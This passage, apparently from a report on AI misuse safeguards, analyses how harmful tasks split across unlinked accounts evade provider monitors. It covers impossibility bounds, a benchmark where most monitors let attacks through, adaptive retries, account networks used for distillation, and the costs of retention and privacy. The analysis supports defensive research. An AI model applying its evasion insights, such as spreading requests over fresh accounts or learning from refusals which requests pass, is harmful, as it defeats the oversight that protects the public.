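A service can have every piece of a harmful task in its logs without knowing which pieces belong together, when they arrive among other people's requests through accounts it cannot connect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues calculated the best that any monitor could do in this case. Their ideal monitor reads every request so far, has unlimited computing power, and identifies exactly which function each request would provide. It is also told which requests are linkable, but not which answers end up with the same party (the access coalitions).

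### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose three unconnected accounts each ask for one of the three functions that a harmful program needs. The accounts may belong to one person or to three programmers who have never met. These are the two worlds mentioned earlier, and because the service's records are identical in both, it cannot use them to tell which one it is in.

Any monitor makes the same decisions in both worlds, provided that any random numbers it uses are also the same. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The logs therefore still match when the second request arrives, and the same reasoning applies to each later decision. If the monitor lets all three requests through, the person with three accounts gets the harmful program. If it blocks any of them, it also blocks an innocent programmer in the other world.

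The service also cannot find out afterwards how many attacks it missed, since its records are the same whether or not anyone combined the answers.

The proof shows that both worlds are possible, but not that they are equally likely. If unrelated people rarely ask for these three functions, a monitor could reasonably guess that there is an attack. How well it can distinguish the two worlds therefore depends on how many innocent requests look like the attacker's.

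### The price of blocking look-alikes

Suppose a task needs a function that lists files and one that uploads them. The attacker requests each once. Ordinary users request the first 10 times and the second 40 times, and the service cannot tell these requests from the attacker's by looking at its logs. Each of the 11 requests for the listing function is equally likely to be the attacker's. To be sure of stopping the task, the service has to block either all 11 of them or all 41 requests for the upload function. Blocking the listing requests turns away 10 innocent requests instead of 40.

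Partial protection blocks proportionally fewer look-alikes. If the monitor blocks the attacker's listing request with probability r, it blocks each look-alike with the same probability on average, or 10r look-alikes in total. Splitting the blocking between the two functions does not help, because getting the same protection through the upload function blocks four times as many look-alikes.

With several tasks, these costs add up. Let D be the number of look-alikes that the service must block to stop every task, using the cheapest function of each, and let B be the number it actually blocks on average. To stop every task with probability at least r, it has to block at least Dr look-alikes. The attacker's chance of success on the least protected task is therefore at least

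1 − B/D.

A service can achieve this minimum by flipping one biased coin for all tasks. With probability B/D it blocks every request for the cheapest function of each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Sharing the coin lowers the chance that any task succeeds. If a service stops each of 91 tasks with probability 90%, that chance is 10% with a shared coin and almost 100% with 91 separate coins.

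In Sun, Zhao and colleagues' data, 91 harmful tasks need 365 functions, and 11,393 benign requests (the matched controls mentioned earlier) are for the same functions. To stop every harmful task, a service would have to block the function in each task that has the fewest benign requests. This would block D = 1,998 benign requests, or 17.5% of the total. If the service blocks only 200 benign requests, the attacker still succeeds about 90% of the time. With a limit of 1%, or about 114 benign requests, the attacker succeeds 94% of the time.

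A service that only wants to stop as many tasks as possible can start with those that require refusing the fewest look-alikes. It can stop a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.2% of the look-alikes, about half the share it would refuse if refusals rose in proportion to the number of tasks stopped. But an attacker who can choose among tasks can still pick one that the service doesn't stop.

To reach the minimum, the service must also know in advance which function of each task will have the fewest look-alikes. On part of the data, the researchers ran a monitor that recognised every function perfectly and blocked any request that would complete a task, no matter who sent it. It blocked 22.4% of the look-alikes, compared with the minimum of 17.1%.

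### When ordinary users are recognisable

The analysis so far assumes that accounts reveal nothing about which requests come from the attacker. Defence can disrupt ordinary use much less when ordinary users keep returning through accounts the service knows, while the attacker uses a new account for each request. The monitor can then block the first request for a chosen function from any unfamiliar account and let familiar accounts through.

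In the most favourable arrangement that Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested, all the look-alikes for a function came from one stable group. The monitor could stop every attack limited to a single attempt by blocking only the first request from one such group per task, a total of 91 requests, or 0.8% of the look-alikes. When every benign user also arrived through a new account, the same protection required blocking 17.5% of them. When the researchers assigned look-alikes to groups at random, median attack success was 80% under a 1% limit on blocking, with a range of 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of arrangements.

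Nobody knows where real services fall in this range, because public data do not show who shares answers or which accounts belong together. An assistant that companies use through long-standing contracts is probably closer to the favourable end than a free chatbot with many new visitors.

### Second attempts

An attacker whose request is blocked can try again, and so can an innocent user. Let R be the number of attempts that each user makes, β the share of benign requests that the service blocks, and d the value of D as a share of all look-alikes. To stop the attacker with probability x, the service has to refuse all R attempts at the cheapest functions, which means refusing a share dx of innocent users R times each. For every innocent user, this produces on average Rdx blocked requests out of 1 + (R − 1)dx requests in total. Setting the ratio equal to β and solving for x gives a minimum attack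 success of

1 − β / (d · [R − (R − 1)β]).

The researchers first checked their formulas on a simplified data set with one look-alike for each of the 365 functions, where d = 91/365 = 0.249. If the service blocks 1% of benign requests, the attacker succeeds at least 1 − 0.01/0.249 = 96% of the time with one attempt. With five attempts, the minimum is 1 − 0.01/(0.249 × 4.96) = 99.2%. The table applies the same 1% limit to this case and to the two extreme arrangements of the full data:

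| Look-alikes | d | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per function, from new accounts | 0.249 | 96% | 98% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| All 11,393, from new accounts | 0.175 | 94% | 97% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| All 11,393, in one stable group per function | 0.008 | 0% | 37% | 75% | 92% |

Part of this increase arises because the formula counts a user who is refused five times as five blocked requests. If the service instead limits the share of users it turns away completely, the minimum attack success is the same for any number of attempts. The formula alone therefore does not show that retries defeat monitors.

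Retries help an attacker much more when the monitor's decisions vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a task needs four functions, and each attempt at a function independently has a 50% chance of getting past the monitor. The attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt per function and 88% of the time with five.

The attacker can also learn from each decision what gets through, while the service learns nothing comparable because it cannot tell whether it blocked an attacker or an innocent user. In Sun, Zhao and colleagues' simulations, attackers who learned from these decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who did not adapt.

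### The test on 91 tasks

The 91 tasks are synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which the researchers ran only in a sandbox. Each look-alike is a request in a harmless setting whose answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers then rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's without changing anything a monitor could see, so the look-alikes are exact by design. The test therefore measures how monitors perform when attacks are indistinguishable from ordinary requests, and provides no evidence about how often this happens in real traffic.

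The researchers compared ten policies, one of which was to have no monitor. Another received the true function of every request, which no real monitor would have. To be acceptable, a policy could block at most 1% of look-alikes and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The first pair of results is for 21 tasks that the researchers had held back for testing, and the second is for 23 tasks from families that no monitor had seen:

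| Policy | Attack success, held-back tasks | Look-alikes blocked | Attack success, new families | Look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model reading single requests | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering of similar requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
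| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with a list of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Record of functions, judged separately | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| True function of every request | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either let nearly all attacks through or exceeded the limits. Choosing the thresholds with hindsight barely helped. On the new families, 96% of attacks still succeeded against the best monitor when it was allowed to block 1% of look-alikes, and 60% succeeded when it was allowed to block 10%.

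Information about the true functions helped little unless the requests were also grouped correctly. The monitor in the last row stopped no attacks that came through new accounts when it kept a separate count for each linkable group. With one count for the whole service, it stopped them all but blocked more than a fifth of the look-alikes. An oracle that also had information about who pooled the answers stopped every attack and blocked no benign requests, because it could block a request only when the answer would give one party its last missing function.

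The researchers also checked that a monitor could succeed on their benchmark under easier conditions. Within the limits, the word-based classifier cut the success rate of one-attempt attacks to about 9%, and the monitor that matched known functions cut it to zero. With a second attempt, attackers succeeded about 99% of the time against either monitor.

The test is weaker evidence about some of the designs than the table suggests. Four of them relied on a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the look-alikes opened with a longer stretch of background text, so the model almost never reached the actual request. This opening text would also have let the word-based classifier separate the original attack requests from the look-alikes almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.9999 with the text and 0.49 once the researchers removed it, but the rotation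 kept this difference from affecting the results.

TwinGate's result looks especially surprising because it caught more than 76% of harmful tasks in Sun, Li and colleagues' own test. The benign requests in that test included pieces of ordinary tasks, split by the same models that split the harmful ones, but these pieces were mostly on different subjects from the harmful tasks. The version in the table also read only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of requests that typically had well over 1,000. After the researchers corrected this, TwinGate's scores separated requests for the 365 functions from unrelated traffic with an AUROC of 0.78, but still distinguished attacks from look-alikes no better than chance.

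### How exact are look-alikes in practice?

Attacks often leave traces that ordinary requests lack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects these traces across accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups requests with similar meanings. When several moderately suspicious requests accumulate in a group, a language model reads them together. About 99% of requests skip this last step and take almost no extra time.

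Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid cyberattacks, each spread over many accounts, among 100 times as many benign conversations. Their monitor, which read across accounts, caught 65.8% of the attacks while interrupting 1.47% of benign conversations. At the same false-positive rate, the best monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55%. Single conversations were therefore often enough to detect an attack, and reading across accounts helped moderately. The benign traffic was ordinary coding and web browsing, while the attacks were cybersecurity exercises, so benign conversations that closely resembled attacks were probably rare. The researchers say that the monitor helps when the fragments of an attack contain enough related evidence to be grouped, and that its advantage narrows as benign traffic grows.

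Some innocent users behave like attackers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) bounds the share of attacks that a monitor can detect by looking for coordinated groups of accounts. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks. The monitor raises the alarm as often in those weeks as in weeks with an attack. If its false-positive rate must stay below α, it can therefore detect at most a share α/π of attacks. With α = 1% and an innocent group in one week out of five, it can detect at most 5% of attacks.

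Khilar tested monitors on real chat logs to which he had added campaigns to copy a model by collecting its answers. On 17 weeks of logs not used for development, the best monitor detected simple campaigns on a narrow subject in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none. But in the development data, innocent groups that ran a standard set of maths questions through several accounts triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the campaigns did.

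These campaigns were also large, sending about 1,640 requests a week from 50 accounts, which made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under observation. When such accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable monitor. A harmful task that takes only seven requests would provide far less evidence.

Linking some of a campaign's accounts can help a service find most of the others, however. When Khilar's method started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found at least 96% of the total by looking for accounts whose requests shifted in the same direction. That result assumes the service knows the size of the campaign and can choose its thresholds with hindsight.

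### New accounts and other sources

Sun, Zhao and colleagues' strongest results require a steady supply of accounts that the service cannot link to each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that accounts can be plentiful. Three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

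Although the accounts were easy to create, Anthropic linked them to the three companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other evidence, including shared payment methods in one case. This evidence comes only from campaigns that Anthropic detected, so it cannot show how many others stayed hidden. Identity checks would make new accounts harder to create, but they would also place some burden on ordinary users.

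The bounds are also too optimistic for the service because they assume that the attacker can get each function only from the service. If another company's model or a freely downloadable one also provides a function, blocking requests for it achieves nothing, and the service has to protect a different function that may have more look-alikes. In some of Jones and colleagues' tests, the capable model solved related harmless tasks rather than parts of the harmful one, and the weak model then used those solutions as examples for the harmful task. In such a case, a service could not list in advance which requests to block.

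The bounds are too pessimistic when tasks overlap, because blocking one function can then stop several tasks. When Sun, Zhao and colleagues merged functions so that tasks shared 80% of them, full protection required blocking 13.4% of look-alikes, down from 17.5%.

### Limiting what the answers give away

A service that cannot tell whom to refuse could instead limit how much anyone learns from its answers. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) develop this idea using the measure of impermissible information leakage described earlier. The expected leakage is the average of this measure over all the replies the service might give.

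A filter provides *information censorship* at level ε if no single question has an expected leakage above ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand (within some chosen range of beliefs). The filter treats each question separately, because an attacker can ask every question in a new conversation. For k questions, the paper bounds the total expected leakage by

kε + Σ I(reply j; earlier replies | the dangerous answer),

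where the sum runs over j = 2, …, k. Each term measures how much the earlier replies reveal about reply j to someone who already knows the dangerous answer. If the replies are independent once that answer is known, or if the answer completely determines them, the sum is zero. Ten questions that leak at most 0.05 bits each then leak at most 0.5 bits together.

With secret sharing, all of the leakage is in the sum. Suppose the answer is a single bit s, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and either value is dangerous to know. One reply is a random bit r and the other is r ⊕ s. Neither reply leaks anything alone, so ε and kε are both 0. Together they reveal s, which is 1 bit. Someone who knows s can work out the second reply from the first, so the sum is also 1 bit. A filter that limits each reply separately does not limit the sum.

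The paper's proof of the bound has a gap. The proof works for ordinary mutual information, which counts every possible conclusion, but one step treats a sum over only the dangerous conclusions as if it covered all of them. For example, suppose a dangerous claim is equally likely to be true or false. Two replies are independent coin flips if the claim is true and always equal if it is false. Neither reply alone leaks anything, and the replies are independent when the claim is true, so the bound gives zero if its sum also counts only the dangerous conclusion. But if the replies differ, the claim must be true, and the expected leakage is about 0.1 bits. The secret-sharing example is unaffected because both values of s count as dangerous.

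### Random refusals and their price

As an example of such a filter, Glukhov and colleagues propose *randomised refusal*. The service gives the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. If empty replies reveal nothing, the expected leakage is t times what it would have been. The service can therefore guarantee a level of ε by setting

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage of any single answer),

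or t = 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 1 bit, and the service wants ten questions to leak at most 0.5 bits in total. If the dependence term is zero, ε has to be 0.05, so t is also 0.05. The service would answer only one question in 20. Honest users pay in the same proportion, since the paper proves that their expected benefit falls to a fraction t of what it was.

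For a single attempt, random refusal can come close to the best possible trade-off. Suppose a task needs four functions with equally many look-alikes, and the service refuses 10% of requests at random. The attacker gets all four answers 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. By the formula 1 − B/D, no policy that blocks 10% of these look-alikes could reduce the attacker's success rate below 60%.

The guarantee for several questions also depends on k, the number of questions one party asks. A service that cannot link requests does not know k and cannot limit it. At t = 0.05, someone who keeps repeating a question gets a real answer after 20 attempts on average. A service that censors single answers therefore still needs to know who is asking. It would also have to calculate the largest leakage over all possible questions and attackers, and the paper offers no way to do this for a real model.

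A milder option is to show less with each answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how many queries three kinds of attack needed against seven models. The attacks needed about 1,000 queries when only the answer text was visible, about 100 when the model's raw scores for possible next words were also visible, and a few dozen when its full reasoning was visible. None of these was a decomposition attack. Forcing attackers to make many more queries also protects a service much less if they can spread the queries over as many accounts as they like.

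A better filter might spare users whose questions have nothing to do with the danger. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under any filter that guarantees ε, what an honest user can learn from an answer is limited to ε plus two terms. The first covers anything the user wants to know that the answer to the dangerous question would not settle, so a filter need not affect someone who asks for a soup recipe. The second covers information that points towards harmless conclusions. For example, if a pharmacist asks whether two medicines are dangerous together, and that is also the attacker's question, the pharmacist could learn that they are safe, but if they are dangerous, the filter has to keep the pharmacist nearly as uncertain as the attacker.

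## What does monitoring the whole cost?

Monitoring a whole task takes more computation than monitoring parts of it, and may require a service to store private data for longer. Users also face false alarms and sometimes limits on who can use a model. Most of these problems get worse when harm is rare or when the pieces of a task are spread over many accounts.

### Rereading a growing history

Suppose a conversation has 70 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 35,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole conversation at every message, it reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, and so on up to 35,000. The total is

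500 × (1 + 2 + … + 70) = 500 × 2,485 ≈ 1.24 million tokens,

or about 36 times as many. As Pramod and colleagues point out, the cost of rereading grows with the square of the number of messages, while the cost of reading each message once grows only in proportion to it.

A service can reduce this cost by checking less often or by summarising older messages:

| How the monitor reads the 70 messages | Tokens read |
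|---|---|
| Each message once | 35,000 |
| The whole history at every message | 1,242,500 |
| The whole history at every tenth message | 140,000 |
| Each new message in full, with a 50-token summary of every earlier one | 155,750 |

A monitor that checks only every tenth message can raise the alarm too late. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the median harm window for decomposed tasks is ten messages, so only about half of the windows would be certain to contain a check. For prompt injection, the median is two messages, and most windows would fall between checks.

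Summaries can leave out the detail that matters, as the results on short reports and limited memory suggest, but they can also help monitors. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models as monitors of agents that operate a computer and reported success rates typically between 65% and 85%. Hierarchical summaries, which condense individual steps before condensing the whole record, raised these rates. The gain was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

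Caching is an alternative that loses no information. A provider stores the model's computations for text it has already processed and charges less when the same text comes up again. If cached text costs a tenth of the usual price, rereading the whole history costs as much as reading 155,750 new tokens, the same as in the last row of the table. Summaries a tenth of the original length would then save nothing compared with caching, and the service would also have to pay for writing them.

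A monitor's output can cost more than its input. Pramod and colleagues usually averaged five verdicts per check, each with a few sentences of reasoning. At 100 tokens per verdict, 70 checks produce 35,000 tokens, as many as the conversation contains. They estimate that asking for step-by-step reasoning multiplies this by another 10 to 100.

Using a smaller model can offset some of the extra computation needed to read the full history. As mentioned earlier, a 2-billion-parameter model that read the full history did slightly better on decomposed tasks than a 27-billion-parameter version that read single messages. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens read, the small model needs less of it for conversations of up to 26 messages. At 70 messages, it needs 2.6 times as much as the large model, unless the service uses caching.

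Within a single conversation, then, the computation needed to monitor the whole is seldom a good reason not to do it. A service can also run a low-compute check on all traffic and a thorough one on a small share, as in the cascade that cut computation to 3.5% of what separate classifiers had used.

### Searching across accounts

When the pieces of a task may come from any account, it is unclear which requests the monitor should read together. A million requests contain about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would take about eight minutes to check the pairs and five years to check the triples. For tasks of seven pieces, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ combinations.

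A service therefore has to choose what to compare. It could keep only the most suspicious 0.1% of the requests, which leaves 1,000 requests and about 166 million triples. But like the buffer of suspicious queries described earlier, this would miss pieces that look ordinary on their own.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests by meaning and stores an average embedding for each group. With a million earlier requests and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, comparing a new request with every earlier one takes a billion multiplications, while comparing it with 1,000 group averages takes a million. The slower step, in which a language model reviews a suspicious group, affects only about 1% of requests.

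The saving depends on related pieces landing in the same group. Six people with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months and found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues responded by letting a request belong to several groups. In the exercise, the monitor also had the unplanned benefit of catching ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt in different accounts.

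Analysis after the fact is cheaper still, since nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) uses a small model to summarise each conversation, groups the summaries by meaning, and uses a larger model to describe each group. At 2024 prices, this cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Clio found a large set of accounts generating search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and the company removed them.

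Clio cannot replace a monitor that blocks requests. It finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, and Anthropic takes no automatic action on its results.

### Reviewing the alarms

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations while flagging 10% of benign ones. The better full-history monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark have similar detection and false-alarm rates. Ten million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. The monitor would raise 95 true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 10,500 would be real. A reviewer who could check 100 conversations a day would need about 10,000 working days to check every flagged conversation.

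In the next table, the monitor still catches 95 harmful conversations as its false-positive rate falls. This assumption is optimistic, because a monitor with a stricter threshold usually misses more harmful conversations.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
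| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

A team that can review 1,000 alarms needs a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or roughly one benign conversation in 11,000. Some monitors cannot be set that strictly, because they give their highest possible score to too many benign conversations.

Such low rates are also hard to test for. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n benign conversations, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Pramod and colleagues evaluated their monitors on 525 benign decomposition tasks, so even zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%. To establish a rate below 0.001%, a service would need 300,000 benign conversations without a false alarm.

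A second, more thorough monitor can read the flagged conversations before any person does. If it kept 80% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones, reviewers would get 76 real cases and 1,000 false ones. In practice it would probably do worse, because the benign conversations that one monitor wrongly flags tend to be unusual, and another may wrongly flag them too. When Anthropic used Clio to examine its own classifiers, it found groups of innocent conversations that the classifiers often flagged, including requests for help with job applications and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

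How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm and on the response to an alarm. If each review costs $5, the monitor with a 10% false-positive rate costs about $53,000 in reviews for every harmful conversation it finds. That could be worth paying to prevent a mass-casualty attack, but not to stop spam. A service can tolerate more false alarms if it responds with a switch to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when a Fable 5 classifier triggers, because this burdens innocent users less than a ban.

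Monitoring conversations together can sometimes cause fewer false alarms than monitoring them separately, because the extra evidence can also show that a conversation is benign. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' tests, which had 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, a monitor that read across accounts interrupted 4.3% of benign conversations when set to catch 85% of attacks. A monitor that read one conversation at a time interrupted 9.0% at the same catch rate. Even at 4.3%, ten million benign conversations would lead to 430,000 interruptions.

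### Keeping the data

A monitor cannot compare a request with earlier ones that the service has deleted. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. The company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had not stored before. By default, no employee can read the stored data. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter.

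The rule covers every Mythos and Fable model listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although some customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the rules for consumers, and OpenAI's developer documentation those for companies that build on its models. As of November 2026, the main periods were:

| Data | How long the company keeps it |
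|---|---|
| Anthropic, business use of Mythos and Fable models | At least 30 days by default |
| Anthropic, consumer chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic, consumer chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI, logs for detecting abuse by business customers | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, customers approved for zero data retention | No prompts or answers, with exceptions such as images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

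A 30-day window covers most tasks that someone completes in one project. But if the pieces of a task arrive over six weeks, the window never contains all of them at once.

Keeping data longer would let a monitor see more, but it would also leave more data for thieves to steal and courts to demand, and most of that data belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. Some customers cannot accept even 30 days of retention, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated firms objected to it. A firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts, and the law may restrict who can read material such as privileged legal documents.

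Anthropic's answer, announced in September 2026, is to leave the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's own staff. The company planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. The content stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. When the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the alert but does not see the content. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

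Both designs keep content away from the developer's employees, but software still has to read it, so the customer has to trust that software and every update to it. In a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, names updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges for such systems.

Sending flags to the customer works well when someone has stolen its login details, because the customer is then a victim and knows which activity is its own. It works less well when the customer is the attacker. Neither announcement describes comparing one customer's records with another's, which a monitor would have to do if someone split a task between two companies.

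### Learning from groups without exposing individuals

Aggregate analysis can still expose individual users when it is used for safety investigations. In Anthropic's general research, Clio removes personal details, discards small groups and checks the descriptions for anything private, so people see only descriptions of large groups. Anthropic turns off the last two protections for safety investigations, because investigators need to find particular accounts. A few authorised employees can then trace the results to individual users.

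The protections can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats and were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found it. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more at once.

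In August 2026, an outside audit that Anthropic commissioned reached a more reassuring result, as its testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who insert their own conversations into the data. Their experiment shows that the design can leak private information, but not that anyone has extracted any from the live system.

Some systems instead offer a mathematical guarantee, usually differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. If the limit is a factor of 3, an alarm that would sound 1% of the time without a person's data can sound at most 3% of the time with it, so it is nearly useless for detecting that person. For ten accounts acting together, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is too large to limit detection in practice. A tool with this guarantee may therefore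 reveal a large campaign but is unlikely to reveal a lone attacker, because the guarantee is designed to protect individuals from exposure.

### Monitoring data that no single monitor can read

Secret sharing can hide a task's purpose from a monitor, but it can also protect users' data from the people who run the monitor. In *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026) divide the monitor among several computers, each of which receives only one share of every value.

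Suppose the value is 200. The monitored system picks two random numbers between 0 and 255, say 90 and 143, and adds a third, 223, so that the three sum to 200 modulo 256. Each of three computers gets one number, called a share. Any one or two of these shares reveal nothing about the value. To add two hidden values, each computer adds its own shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying or comparing hidden values requires the computers to exchange messages and sometimes to use a different kind of share.

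At each step, the computers reveal only whether the rule has been broken. They can also carry hidden totals from one step to the next, which gives the monitor a memory that no single computer can read.

One test checked the rule that an office building must never contain more employees of type B than of type A. With 1,000 doors to track, each step took 0.18 seconds. A rule about 1,000 software locks took 1.27 seconds and 3.6 megabytes of data per step. Across these tests and one that tracked a moving car, steps took between 0.06 and about 1.3 seconds. An earlier cryptographic method took at least 18 seconds for comparable rules.

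This speed depends on trusting the computers that run the method. The version Karimi and colleagues tested used three computers and assumed that all three would follow the protocol and that no two would pool their information, although they introduce the method as requiring only one honest computer. Organisations with competing interests could each run one computer, which would make collusion less likely but not impossible.

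In the clinic example, two companies could use such a protocol to find out whether their requests concern the same clinic, without showing each other the requests. But each company would first have to turn its request into a label, and they would have to know in advance that the clinic was the detail to compare. The tested rules are fixed formulas. Using a language model to judge whether two requests form a harmful plan takes far more computation, and the experiments do not show that the protocol could handle it at a useful speed.

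### Restricting who can use a model

Privacy technology does not identify which accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks can help by making new accounts harder to get. In the most favourable case described earlier, linking accounts could let a service stop every single-attempt attack by blocking 0.8% of look-alike requests instead of 17.5%.

Requiring an identity check for every account affects more people than blocking look-alikes, which affects only those who ask for sensitive functions. Some people lack identity documents, and others, such as a journalist protecting a source or a patient with an embarrassing question, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Checks are easier to justify when they apply only to the most dangerous capabilities.

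Anthropic divides access in roughly this way. Its Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available. Only approved partners can use Mythos. A hospital or software company with an approved project gets a more useful tool, while an independent researcher doing equally legitimate work may have to accept Fable's false alarms.

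Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and OpenAI can exclude a model from a particular customer's arrangement if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Fewer customers lose privacy this way than under a general retention rule, but OpenAI first needs some reason to suspect the right customers.

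Approval usually identifies an organisation, not the individual user. Thousands of employees may use a model through one company account, and only the company can tell them apart. Anthropic also reports misuse through stolen business credentials, which let an attacker appear to be a customer who has already passed every check.

A check at one developer also doesn't link a user's requests there to the same user's requests at another. Developers could exchange alarms, but a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would then report a million innocent conversations to other developers in order to report 95 harmful ones, and someone wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all of them. Sharing only cases that a reviewer has confirmed would protect innocent users better, but if the pieces sent to each company look harmless, no company would have a confirmed case to share.
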